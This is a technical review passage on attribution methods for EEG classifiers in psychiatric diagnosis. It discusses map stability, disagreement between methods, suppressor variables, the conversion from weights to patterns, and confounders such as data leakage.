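Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained networks with different seeds, orders of training data or rates of dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced a given map. If it is right in a fraction M of cases, the consistency of the two networks is

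C = 1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|,

which they averaged over pairs of networks. For networks that detected fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, with about 76 percent accuracy, consistency was 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with integrated gradients. A value of 0.33 means that the classifier identified the right network about 83 percent of the time. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, reached 0.94 on handwritten digits, where single neural networks scored below 0.07.

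These figures probably make neural networks look less stable than they are. A small but systematic difference in one corner of the image is enough to tell two maps apart, so a consistency of 0.33 does not mean that two thirds of the map changed. The result for support vector machines is unsurprising, because their training problem has essentially one best solution, so the random seed has little effect. More important for EEG research, Watson and colleagues found only weak correlations between consistency and two measures of explanation quality, so a map can pass a faithfulness test on one network and still change after retraining.

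Some learned patterns recur when a network is retrained. In *Explainable AI Insights Into EEG Classification and Its Alignment to Neural Correlates*, Eilts, Ivucic and colleagues (2026) trained EEGNet to recognise which of two voices a person was listening to. They left out each of 16 participants in turn and repeated this ten times with one shared seed and ten times with different seeds. For each class, the filters in the last convolutional layer formed two clusters, and every network contributed filters to both. They saw the same division in two other non-psychiatric tasks. However, they found the clusters in a UMAP projection, which can exaggerate how separate groups are.

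Eilts and colleagues compared whole networks and found that the correlations between the networks' activations were clearly below 1, even when the networks shared a seed. Using different seeds lowered the correlations only slightly. Any two training sets had 14 of their 15 people in common, but the researchers took each network's activations from its own held-out participant, so some of the variation comes from differences between people rather than between networks.

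The evidence for depression is thinner. Ramaiah and colleagues classified 102 young adults by their score on a depression questionnaire. The rank stability of the channel scores was 0.69 across folds and 0.63 between two recordings of the same people about an hour apart. They trained the networks only on the first recording, so a map can change noticeably within an hour even without retraining. Only 29 participants had elevated symptoms, which makes both figures uncertain.

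Changing the architecture can have a larger effect. Ma and Wang applied integrated gradients to two foundation models, CBraMod and EEGMamba, fine-tuned on the same depression data. The models' top-five channel lists shared C4, F3 and F8 for patients (J = 0.43), but only T3 for controls (J = 0.11). Two random lists of five from 19 channels would share 1.3 on average.

### Five methods on one depression classifier

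The most detailed comparison of methods in depression comes from Šarčević and Frid, whose five InceptionTime networks had a mean accuracy of 0.914. They compared the average channel rankings that the methods produced. With 19 channels there are 171 pairs, so each value of tau corresponds to a number of reversed pairs:

| Methods compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order, of 171 |
|---|---|---|
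| Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.93 | about 6 |
| Integrated gradients and permutation | 0.89 | about 9 |
| Grad-CAM and permutation | 0.87 | about 11 |
| DeepSHAP and each other method | 0.36 to 0.44 | about 48 to 55 |

Two unrelated rankings of 19 channels have a tau between −0.33 and 0.33 about 95 percent of the time, so DeepSHAP agreed with the other methods only a little more than expected by chance.

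The value of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks because Grad-CAM cannot rank channels in this network. The channel scores listed under its name come from input times gradient, a close relative of integrated gradients. When Ma and Wang used Grad-CAM alone, its average correlation with the other methods for CBraMod was −0.36 for healthy controls and 0.73 for patients.

Šarčević and Frid attribute DeepSHAP's different ranking to its use of Shapley values, but other differences could explain it. For example, integrated gradients used a different baseline and covered only correctly classified segments. Running both methods on the same segments with the same baseline would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods themselves.

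*E-MDD* gives reason to doubt that DeepSHAP's results always differ markedly from those of other methods. In that depression classifier, DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and occlusion had rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, and any two of their top-20 lists shared 17 to 19 entries. But the methods scored latent features fed into a small network rather than electrodes at the input of a deep one, so their rankings had less room to differ.

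Stability across folds was similar for all five methods, with coefficients of variation from 0.55 to 0.58. This is slightly more variation than in the example above, where the channel had scores from 1 to 5. Each network had its own test participants, so these coefficients combine differences between networks with differences between people.

Šarčević and Frid also calculated the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly a map distributes importance:

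G = (average difference between two channels) / (2 × average score).

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all channels have the same score and close to 1 if one channel has the entire score. Occlusion had the most concentrated map, at 0.234, and even its scores were spread fairly evenly. The paper describes DeepSHAP's map as the most concentrated, but that map had the lowest value, 0.185, so its scores were the most evenly spread.

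By this formula, two randomly chosen channels differ by 37 to 47 percent of the average score. If scores follow a bell curve, a coefficient of variation of 0.55 to 0.58 means that the same channel differs between two folds by 62 to 65 percent of its average. Moving to another fold may therefore change a score more than moving to another electrode. Some of this variation could be harmless, because all scores may be larger in one network than in another. A table of Kendall's tau between the five networks' rankings would show how much the order of the channels changes.

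Sequential rank agreement, which measures overlap between lists of the top-ranked channels as the lists get longer, ranged from 0.30 to 0.43. Without a chance level for comparison, these values do not establish whether the rankings are stable. If the measure is the share of common channels, averaged over all lengths from 1 to 19, random rankings would score 0.53.

The instability of the time-point maps is expected because the segments started at fixed intervals rather than at events. Nothing in particular happens 0.7 seconds into every segment, so there is no common pattern to find by averaging over segments, however stable the network is.

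### Is agreement between methods evidence that they are right?

Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about their use of explanation methods. Of those interviewed, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86 percent of responses about how to resolve such conflicts were either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing.

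It is reasonable to trust two methods more when they agree, because if they make different assumptions, they should also make different errors and are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong ranking. Some of Ma and Wang's results fit this argument. For CBraMod and patients with depression, the five methods other than Grad-CAM agreed closely, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.91, and their scores also matched the effect of masking each channel (0.88 to 0.97). For EEGMamba and healthy controls, integrated gradients agreed least with the other four methods and also matched the masking results least well.

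Agreement between methods does not support an explanation when the methods share a weakness. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) replaced the weights of an image network with random numbers, layer by layer. Maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, did not change. Such maps would also be stable under retraining, because they depend so little on what the network has learned.

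In Ma and Wang's results for BIOT on the abnormal clinical EEG, most of the methods may have been wrong. Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, SHAP and LIME had average correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 with the other methods, but only −0.02 to 0.27 with the masking results. Occlusion had a lower average correlation with the other methods (0.33) but the highest correlation with the masking results (0.76). Choosing the method that agreed best with the others would have meant choosing GradientSHAP, whose correlation with the masking results was about zero. However, the masking test is biased towards occlusion, and the results come from one person's recording.

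Developers can also control how much explanation methods disagree about a network by using the training approach in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). A network trained this way may really be easier to explain, but the agreement is partly a result of the training goal, so it is no longer an independent check.

Agreement should therefore count for more when the methods work differently. In Šarčević and Frid's study, the tau of 0.89 between integrated gradients and permutation is better evidence than the 0.93, because permutation uses no gradients and only measures how the output changes. But both methods explain the same networks, so they would also agree if those networks relied on a muscle artefact or on the age difference between the groups.

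### Consensus maps and combining networks

Šarčević and Frid combined their five methods into a consensus ranking headed by T6, O2, F4, Fz and T4. Integrated gradients, input times gradient and permutation gave nearly the same ranking, so the consensus in effect counts that ranking three times. Together, these methods can outweigh DeepSHAP, regardless of why its ranking differs. Grouping similar methods and weighting each group equally would reduce this problem, but the result would still mix scores that measure different things.

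Combining one method's maps over many networks gives a result with a clearer meaning. For integrated gradients and exact Shapley values, it is even an exact explanation. If K networks have outputs f₁ to f_K, and F is their average, the score of input i is

φᵢ(F) = [φᵢ(f₁) + φᵢ(f₂) + … + φᵢ(f_K)] / K,

as long as the segment and baseline are the same for all of them. The average of the signed maps therefore explains the average prediction. An average of absolute values does not have this property. A few networks may not be enough to make the result stable, though. Watson and colleagues found that an ensemble of three chest X-ray networks had a consistency of 0.34, practically the same as single networks.

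In 2024, Ellis and colleagues combined explanations over 50 rounds of training. They used the same recordings as in their 2023 study, with a new random split by person in each round. For a network design from earlier work, they set one channel at a time to zero and measured the loss of accuracy over all 50 rounds. The most important channels were Cz, P4, Pz, C4, O1, O2, F4 and F7. In the 2023 study, where they explained a single network with LRP, O1 and O2 received very little relevance. Both the number of networks and the explanation method changed between the studies, so either could account for the difference.

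Ellis and colleagues also trained two new designs whose internal filters are easier to inspect. The seventh filter in one network does not correspond to the seventh in another, so they pooled the 20 first-layer filters from each of the 50 networks and sorted these 1,000 filters into three clusters by frequency content. In each network, they tested whether the filters in a cluster responded differently to patients and controls, and counted the networks with a significant difference. Filters with high beta power responded more strongly to patients, but the difference was significant in no more than 36 percent of networks for any one channel.

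The correlations between channels' activations were more consistent. In one design, 14 pairs of channels had correlations that differed significantly between patients and controls in more than 80 percent of networks, and in the other design 13 pairs did. Eight pairs met this threshold in both designs, whereas about one would be expected to if the pairs were chosen at random from the 171 possible.

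These counts overstate how well the findings replicate. Each test set contained about six people, with roughly 100 overlapping segments per person, and the significance tests treated the segments as separate observations. Ordinary differences between a few people can therefore appear as significant differences between diagnoses. Each person also appeared in about five of the 50 test sets, so the rounds were not independent. Training more networks reduces the effect of random initialisation but does not enlarge the sample of 58 people. Ellis and colleagues suggest using several initialisations per split, which would help separate the effect of the starting weights from the effect of which participants were used for training.

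## Why an important channel need not differ between patients and controls

A map can pass tests of faithfulness and stability and still highlight a channel where patients and controls have the same activity. One reason is that the channel may be a suppressor variable, which helps a model only by cancelling noise in other inputs. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers about this problem in linear classifiers. Later work has extended the warning to most attribution methods.

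### Subtracting one channel from another

Their simplest example has two channels. Channel 1 records a signal of interest s plus noise d, and channel 2 records only the noise:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

Suppose that s is 1 in patients and −1 in controls, and that d follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 in both groups. Channel 2 then has the same distribution in patients and controls, so a classifier that sees only channel 2 is right half the time. A classifier that sees only channel 1 is right 69 percent of the time, because the noise is often larger than the signal. A classifier that sees both can compute

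f = x₁ − x₂ = s

and classify everyone correctly.

Training rewards accuracy, so a well-trained model will give channel 2 a weight of −1, and most attribution methods will then give it a score. For a patient's segment with s = 1 and d = 2, the voltages are 3 and 2, and input times gradient gives

φ₁ = 3 × 1 = 3 and φ₂ = 2 × (−1) = −2.

The scores correctly add up to the output of 1, but channel 2 carries no diagnostic information. Averaging absolute scores over many segments, as Šarčević and Frid did, still gives about 1.8 for channel 1 and 1.6 for channel 2. Relevance rules that hide negative contributions don't solve this either. If s = 1 and d = −2, the contributions are −1 and +2, so only channel 2 appears on the map.

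A suppressor can even get the larger weight. In a second example from the 2013 paper, the groups differ only in channel 1, but the best linear classifier gives channel 2, the suppressor, twice the weight of channel 1. The correlation with the diagnosis is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone and 0.92 for their weighted sum.

The argument depends on how closely the noise in the two channels matches. If channel 2 also had its own noise, with the same variance as d, its best weight would be half that of channel 1, and with nine times that variance, a tenth. In practice, channel 2 is also unlikely to be perfectly independent of the diagnosis. If it picked up a tenth of s, it would differ slightly between the groups, but the model would still subtract it at full strength, so its importance would be out of proportion to the difference.

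### Shared noise in EEG

Scalp EEG meets the conditions for suppression unusually well. Volume conduction spreads signals from blinks, muscle tension and background rhythms such as alpha across many electrodes almost instantly, so subtracting one channel from another can cancel much of this noise. Cleaning the recordings removes some eye and muscle activity but leaves brain activity unrelated to the diagnosis, which is also noise for the classifier.

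Suppression can also occur over time. A network that classifies responses to a sound may subtract the activity before the sound from the activity after it. Both intervals then get high scores, although the interval before the sound cannot contain a response.

Haufe and colleagues demonstrated the difference between weights and sources in a five-minute recording from one man with his eyes closed. They used a method that finds weighted sums of the 59 channels in which the alpha rhythm is strong. In all five sums they examined, the largest weights were at central electrodes, although three of the rhythms came from the back of the head. A single source in the brain accounted poorly for the maps of the weights (correlations of 0.27 to 0.56) but well for the maps of where each rhythm appeared on the scalp (0.96 to 0.98).

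That study did not involve predicting a diagnosis, and we don't know how often psychiatric EEG classifiers rely on suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that the size of the effect is hard to estimate and probably varies between applications. It recommends simulations that resemble the data in question.

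### From weights to patterns

For linear models there is a remedy. A model's weights describe how to extract an output from the channels. The corresponding pattern describes how strongly that output is present in each channel. If the output is ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the pattern a satisfies

x = aŝ + ε,

where ε is whatever part of the recording is uncorrelated with the output. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ removes ε and leaves Cov(x, ŝ) = a × Var(ŝ). Since ŝ is a weighted sum of the channels, Cov(x, ŝ) equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. The pattern is therefore

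a = Σw / Var(ŝ).

In the two-channel example, s has variance 1 and d has variance 4. The variances of the channels are 5 and 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying by the weights 1 and −1 gives

channel 1: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1,
channel 2: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0.

The output also has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), and channel 2 disappears from the map.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion from weights to patterns on 100 simulated data sets with 64 channels, in which 60 percent of the recording was a strong distractor and 10 percent was signal. The weights of a logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Two common ways of keeping the weights small raised this only to 0.65 and 0.76. After conversion, all three versions reached at least 0.96. The patterns also varied much less between data sets than the weights did, which suggests that some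 of the instability of EEG maps comes from changes in the noise that the models cancel.

The quality of a pattern depends on the quality of the model. Suppose training stops early and the model computes x₁ − 0.5x₂. Its output is s + 0.5d, which still classifies 84 percent of people correctly, but the pattern is now (1.5, 1). Channel 2's value is no longer zero because the output still contains some of that channel's noise.

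One way to avoid this is to replace the model's output with the diagnosis, which gives each channel's covariance with the diagnosis. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the two calculations give the same map up to a constant. The corrected map is then the difference between the average patient and the average control, which researchers could have computed without training a classifier.

### The statistical association property

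Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn this idea into a requirement for attribution methods. A method has the statistical association property if a significant score for an input implies that the input is statistically associated with the target:

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent.

Here eⱼ is the score of input j, and y is the target, such as the diagnosis. Under this implication, a method may ignore an input that differs between the groups, for example because the model doesn't use it, but it must not highlight one that doesn't differ.

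Most popular methods fail by this definition. The 2026 paper lists gradients, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, integrated gradients, LIME, Shapley values, two versions of SHAP, permutation importance, partial dependence plots (which show the average output as one input varies) and counterfactual explanations (which look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision). Much of the list comes from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), which derives formulas for a slightly more general version of the two-channel problem. The table shows the methods applied to the example, with a flat baseline for those that need one.

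| Method | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Input times gradient, basic LRP, integrated gradients, LIME | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, absent channel filled in from reference data | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, absent channel inferred from the other one | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Permutation, increase in mean squared error | 10 | 8 |
| Average output given the channel's value | 0.64 | 0 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

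The methods in the last two rows give channel 2 a score of 0 because they account for how the channels vary together in the recordings. Most of the others use only the model or change one channel at a time. Wilming and colleagues' formula for integrated gradients contains squared voltages, which cannot be right for a linear model, but the correct formula also gives a nonzero score.

In the benchmark by Wilming, Budding and colleagues, linear classifiers sorted small artificial images. The signal appeared in the two left corners and a distractor in the two top corners, so the top right corner contained no information about the class. LRP and permutation importance gave that corner much more importance than the bottom left, where the signal appeared without the distractor. The researchers also scored how well each method separated informative from uninformative pixels, where 0.5 is chance and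 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, while patterns came close to 1 when the signal was strong.

Passing a faithfulness test does not show that a channel differs between patients and controls. Deleting channel 2 from the example lowers accuracy from 100 to 69 percent, so a removal test would confirm that channel 2 is important. Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for their version of the problem and point out that such tests are in effect attribution methods themselves. Retraining does not solve the problem either, because every well-trained network will learn the same subtraction. Haufe and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that a method may then highlight the suppressor consistently, which makes the wrong conclusion more convincing.

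### What should attribution mean?

One reply is that the attribution is working as intended, because it is meant to describe the model, and channel 2 does affect the model's output. A method that gave the channel a score of 0 would leave out part of the calculation. Sarpong and Commey define attribution in this narrow sense, as splitting a single prediction into contributions from its inputs.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right method depends on the purpose. Applicants refused a loan want to know what the bank's model responds to. In a test on real loan data, the predicted risk of default fell fastest when the inputs changed were those that SHAP with reference data ranked highest. A biologist looking for genes that determine the response to a drug cares little about any one model. In a simulation with 40 relevant genes among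 1,000, the other version of SHAP, which infers absent inputs from those present, found more of the relevant genes.

However, even that version gives channel 2 a score in the table. The gene simulation could not reveal this weakness, because the response depended directly on the 40 genes and the best model would give the other 960 no weight. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example with a suppressor, in which a model predicts diabetes from a patient's blood glucose and the carbohydrates in their breakfast. A large breakfast can explain a high glucose reading in a patient without diabetes, so the Shapley values make the breakfast look protective.

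Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, argue that no single notion of importance is correct and define several ways in which an input can be irrelevant. Channel 2 is relevant by three of their definitions: changing it alone changes the output, leaving it out lowers the best achievable accuracy, and it adds information once channel 1 is known. For example, if x₁ is 3, the probability that the person is a patient is 82 percent, and learning that x₂ is 2 makes this certain. But channel 2 on its own is not associated with the diagnosis. Neither channel is causally relevant, since changing the voltage at an electrode would not change anyone's diagnosis.

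Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on what researchers want from the map.

### Using the map to check a model

Attribution is the right information for some checks. For example, users can predict from the attribution map that the classifier will lose much of its accuracy if another hospital's recordings lack channel 2.

The map is less helpful for finding out why the model uses a channel. Suppose d is jaw-muscle activity. When someone clenches their jaw, both voltages change by the same amount and the output stays the same. A developer who sees channel 2 highlighted may wrongly conclude that the network mistakes muscle tension for depression. If the developer then removes channel 2 to make the model safer, the output will start to follow muscle tension. To test whether the model responds to muscle tension, the developer would need to add realistic muscle activity to both channels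 together and see whether the output changes.

*Feature salience* (2026) describes the same ambiguity for images with a watermark and concludes that attribution alone cannot distinguish a model that uses the watermark to reduce noise from one that has learned it as a shortcut. A confounder, which is associated with the label, can produce the same attribution map as a suppressor.

More generally, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that models can have identical attributions at a given input and still respond completely differently when that input changes. The result applies to methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP, whose scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. Running the model on many altered inputs shows more reliably how it behaves.

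### Using the map to find biomarkers

If an attribution describes only the model, a highlighted electrode is not evidence that activity there differs in patients, so it does not establish a biomarker. Wilming and colleagues note that readers usually interpret a brain region that is "important" for predicting a disease as a correlate or even a cause of it.

A channel's relevance can differ between patients and controls even when the distribution of its voltages does not. Suppose the model computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is 1 for patients and 0 for controls. In controls the gradient is 0, so both channels score 0. In patients the gradient for channel 2 is −1, and its absolute score averages about 1.6. A statistical test would show a large group difference in the relevance of channel 2, although its voltages have the same distribution in both groups. The four channels where Yi and colleagues found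 different LRP relevance in men with depression could therefore include some where the EEG does not differ.

A defender of attribution could argue that the association property is too strict, because some real differences exist only in combinations of channels. Suppose two channels each take the values 1 and −1 equally often, and always have the same sign in patients and opposite signs in controls. Neither channel differs between the groups on its own, but their product is always 1 in patients and −1 in controls. Abnormal synchrony between brain regions could produce a pattern like this. An attribution method that highlights both channels would then violate the property, even though the channels together distinguish the groups.

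Martin and Haufe accept that judging features one at a time misses such cases. (Their printed example uses inputs of 0 and 1, which makes each input associated with the product, but the example works with −1 and 1.) They propose Shapley values that use knowledge of which variables cause which. Their analysis assumes that no unmeasured variable influences several of the inputs, but scalp EEG violates this assumption because each brain source reaches many electrodes. A simpler solution for EEG is to measure the pair's synchrony and compare it between the groups.

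### PatternLocal

The conversion from weights to patterns works for linear models, and a deep network has no single set of weights. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapt the idea to individual predictions with a method called PatternLocal. It first approximates the network near one input x* with a weighted sum, as LIME does. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those close to x*, and calculates how each feature varies with the output ỹ of the approximation:

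a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

where λ is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable.

A toy example has two signals, s₁ and s₂, and one source of noise, d, recorded in three channels: x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so a good model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), using x₃ only to cancel the noise in the other channels. At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradients for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, 2 and 1, so x₃ looks as important as x₁ even though it contains only noise. PatternLocal reduces the score of x₃ almost to zero.

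This calculation holds only if the neighbourhood is wide, because within a small one the channels no longer show the shared noise that the correction relies on. Suppose that s in the two-channel example also follows a bell curve, and that the weights of the training examples fall off as a bell curve around x*. If the weighting curve has a standard deviation of 10, channel 2 gets −0.04 times the score of channel 1. If the standard deviation is 1, channel 2 gets −0.8 times that score, and most of the correction is lost. With a narrow neighbourhood, the explanation describes a nonlinear network better but removes less of the suppressor.

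Gjølbye and colleagues tested the method on 64 × 64 images of simple shapes in noise. It clearly outperformed other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of shapes, or when the shapes moved and rotated. In the hardest condition, where the shapes moved and the noise was similar in neighbouring pixels, it did no better than two edge-detection filters, and sometimes worse. Those filters don't use the model, but they suit images with sharp outlines. In a second test, the networks classified MRI brain slices with artificial lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues report that the method outperformed the others, and they show two slices in which the areas it highlighted match the lesions more closely than LIME's.

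In both tests, each method's settings were chosen by comparing its maps with the known answer on separate images. Psychiatric EEG has no known answer, so researchers would have to choose settings such as the width of the neighbourhood in another way, perhaps with simulated recordings.

PatternLocal also needs enough representative training data near each explained example, and each feature must mean the same thing in every example. MRI slices can be aligned by anatomy, but resting EEG segments start at arbitrary moments. Each segment also contains 7,600 voltages, so even the nearest training segment may be far away. Band power in each channel would be easier to compare, but the correction might be less accurate because sources add up in voltage, not in power.

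The two benchmarks contain no EEG, so they cannot show how well the method would work for psychiatric diagnosis. Yi, Ellis, Chang, Almadhor and their colleagues all used explanation methods without this kind of correction.

### Comparing the recordings directly

If a map highlights T4, researchers can measure a property of the signal there, such as beta power, average it for each person and compare the groups. Unlike the map, this comparison would show whether the property is higher or lower in patients, and by how much. Researchers should choose the channel using one set of people and test it in another. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the inputs that both the attribution method and such a test identify.

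Band power may be the wrong property to compare, since a network can respond to the shape of a wave. A broader check is to train a new classifier on T4 alone and test it on new people. If it does better than chance, T4 contains information related to the diagnosis, though that information may come from a confounder such as medication. In the two-channel example, the accuracy would be 69 percent for channel 1 and 50 percent for channel 2.

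A nonsignificant difference is harder to interpret, because the channel may be a suppressor or part of a combination, or the study may be too small. With 70 people in each group, as in Šarčević and Frid's study, a test at the 5 percent level detects a difference of 0.5 standard deviations about 84 percent of the time, but a difference of 0.2 only about 20 percent of the time. Salami and colleagues had only 43 participants, so they could not tell whether their nonsignificant result at FCz reflected a suppressor or a small real difference. Strong noise also makes a real signal harder to detect. In the 64-channel simulation from 2013, the correlation with the class fell sharply where the distractor overlapped the signal, although the signal was just as strong there.

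## Confounders and recording artefacts: what explanations reveal and miss

The signal in an EEG channel can differ between patients and controls for reasons other than the illness. Patients take medication, sleep badly and may be recorded in a different building from the controls. A network trained only to predict the diagnosis will use any of these differences that improve its predictions.

| Shortcut | Why it may go with the diagnosis | What it changes in the recording |
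|---|---|---|
| Medication | Patients take psychiatric drugs, controls usually don't | Power and coherence in several bands |
| Age | Volunteers are often younger than patients | Speed of the alpha rhythm, among other things |
| Sex | Depression is more common in women | Beta power, pattern across the scalp |
| Drowsiness | Poor sleep, sedating drugs | Weaker alpha, stronger theta |
| Muscle activity | Tension, restlessness | Fast activity, often at the temples |
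| Eye activity | Anxiety, fatigue, cues on a screen | Slow waves at the front of the head |
| Device and site | A hospital records the patients, a laboratory the controls | Noise, filtering, electrode contact |
| Personal identity | The same person's segments are in the training and test data | Anything stable in that person's EEG |

Attribution can expose a shortcut that has a distinct scalp location or timing, such as an eye movement, but many of the shortcuts in the table have neither.

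### Recognising the person

Shuffling segments before splitting them into training and test data lets a network score well by recognising individuals. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) lists slow drifts, electrode contact quality and the brain's background state as things that neighbouring segments share.

In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) measured the effect using a previously published network design. They trained it to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 who complained of poor memory but had no measurable impairment. Accuracy was 99.8 percent with shuffled segments, but 53.0 percent on people whose data were not used in training, with a confidence interval that included chance. The dementia group was ten years older on average, which should have made the task easier.

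Others have since repeated the comparison for psychiatric diagnoses. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) used three public data sets, including a widely used one with 14 patients and 14 controls. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) studied 121 children with and without ADHD. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (Geethapriya and Pattabiraman, 2026) tested six classifiers on the same children.

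| Study | Data | Classifier | Accuracy, segments shuffled | Accuracy, people held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookshire and colleagues | Alzheimer's, 98 people | Convolutional network | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Racz and Csukly | Schizophrenia, 28 people | Decision trees on EEG features | 97.5% | 64.7% |
| Racz and Csukly | Schizophrenia, 77 people | REVE with a linear classifier | 88.8% | 59.4% |
| Racz and Csukly | Schizophrenia, 84 adolescents | Convolutional network | 85.3% | 81.3% |
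| Aggul | ADHD, 121 children | Decision trees on EEG features | 95.6% (balanced) | 61.0% (balanced) |
| Geethapriya and Pattabiraman | ADHD, 121 children | Support vector machine on band power | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Geethapriya and Pattabiraman | ADHD, 121 children | Convolutional network | 75.2% | 72.7% |

The inflation in accuracy ranges from 2.5 to 47 percentage points. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman conclude that convolutional networks trained on raw EEG are resistant to it, but the network that lost 47 points in Brookshire and colleagues' study was also of this kind. A likelier explanation for Geethapriya and Pattabiraman's result is that their network never fitted individuals closely, since it reached only 75 percent accuracy even when the same people appeared in the training and test data. It classified about 70 percent of all segments as ADHD, so it misclassified nearly half of the control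 segments.

Splitting data by segment rather than by person is common. Of 63 studies that Brookshire and colleagues reviewed, only 17 clearly kept each person's data in either the training set or the test set, including three of the nine on depression. Racz and Csukly examined 119 evaluations from 95 papers on schizophrenia. They found leakage in 74 and none in 25, and could not tell in the other 20. The median best accuracy was 97 percent with leakage and 86 percent without.

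Information from the test data can leak into training even when the split is correct. Racz and Csukly reduced each person to a single set of averaged features, so segments from one person could not appear in both the training and test sets. But choosing the best features on the whole data set, including the test people, still raised accuracy by about 9 points. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features* describes a simpler problem. Its data set uses the same identification numbers in the patient and control folders, so software that identifies people by number alone treats two people as one.

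An attribution map is unlikely to reveal that a network recognises individual people. Lin and colleagues traced part of a person's EEG signature to the smooth decline in power from low to high frequencies, on which rhythms such as alpha stand out as peaks. Removing this background lowered the accuracy of identifying people from LaBraM's and CBraMod's embeddings by 9 to 19 points, though it made no measurable difference for REVE. The background is present at every electrode and in every frequency band, so a map cannot single it out by highlighting a particular electrode or band. Comparing accuracy with and without the same people in both the training and test data reveals the problem much more directly. In a data set on chronic stress, an earlier evaluation that allowed this overlap had reported up to 90 percent balanced accuracy, while Lin and colleagues got 43 to 50 percent when they tested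 on people held out of training.

### Heartbeats and eye movements

Explanation has worked best where the shortcut has a known location. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues fine-tuned LaBraM and explained it with AttnLRP, the version of LRP for attention layers. They first tried a task whose answer they knew, detecting heartbeats in the EEG of 41 people watching virtual-reality scenes. The heart's electrical field reaches the scalp and is strongest at the electrode nearest the heart, which in their 64-electrode cap was Iz, low on the back of the head. Their five trained networks reached about 75 percent balanced accuracy, and in all five the relevance was concentrated at Iz.

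They then studied recordings of 106 people who closed their left or right fist, or imagined doing so. They trained 15 networks: five by fine-tuning LaBraM, five by training only a new output stage for it, and five from random starting weights. Only two, both fine-tuned, exceeded 70 percent balanced accuracy on new people, and most of the others were close to chance. In the networks that failed, relevance was concentrated around the eyes, at electrodes such as AF7, AF8, Fp1 and Fp2. The cue for each movement appeared on the left or right of the screen, so people probably glanced towards it.

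Even the successful networks may not have relied on hand movement. Their relevance lay at the sides of the head, towards the front, farther from the hand area than from areas that other research links to eye movements. Across the 15 networks, those with more relevance at FT7, an electrode in front of the left ear, did better on new people (a rank correlation of 0.83).

To test this suspicion, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained 20 new networks on each of three sets of electrodes. Mean balanced accuracy was 66 percent with all 64 electrodes, 64 percent with only ten suspect electrodes at the sides, and 58 percent with all but those ten. Those ten electrodes therefore record most of the information the networks use. But they include C5 and C6, which are next to the usual sites for hand movement, and the researchers did not remove ten other electrodes for comparison. An eye tracker would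 have given more direct evidence.

The maps are also less informative about why the other networks failed, because a relevance map looks the same whether a network uses eye signals that follow the cue or has memorised accidental features of the training trials, many of them at electrodes near the eyes. Accuracy near chance suggests memorisation, since a network that used eye signals should have worked on new people too if people's eyes reliably followed the cue.

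Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues call the interpretation of these maps "inherently ambiguous" and warn that judging them by eye risks subjective bias. Signs flipped between retrained networks, so the colours could not show which activity favoured which answer.

Their third experiment, on emotional arousal, illustrates the difficulty. Relevance was concentrated in a central cluster around Cz and at P6, near the back of the head on the right, where earlier studies had found signs of arousal. The central cluster could reflect a bodily readiness to act or the thumb movements people used to report their feelings. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues lean towards readiness, because the cluster was absent when networks predicted how pleasant the feelings were, even though people reported this with the same thumb. But people may move their thumbs more when they are aroused, whether the feeling is pleasant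 or not. The networks were right only about 55 percent of the time, no better than a conventional method.

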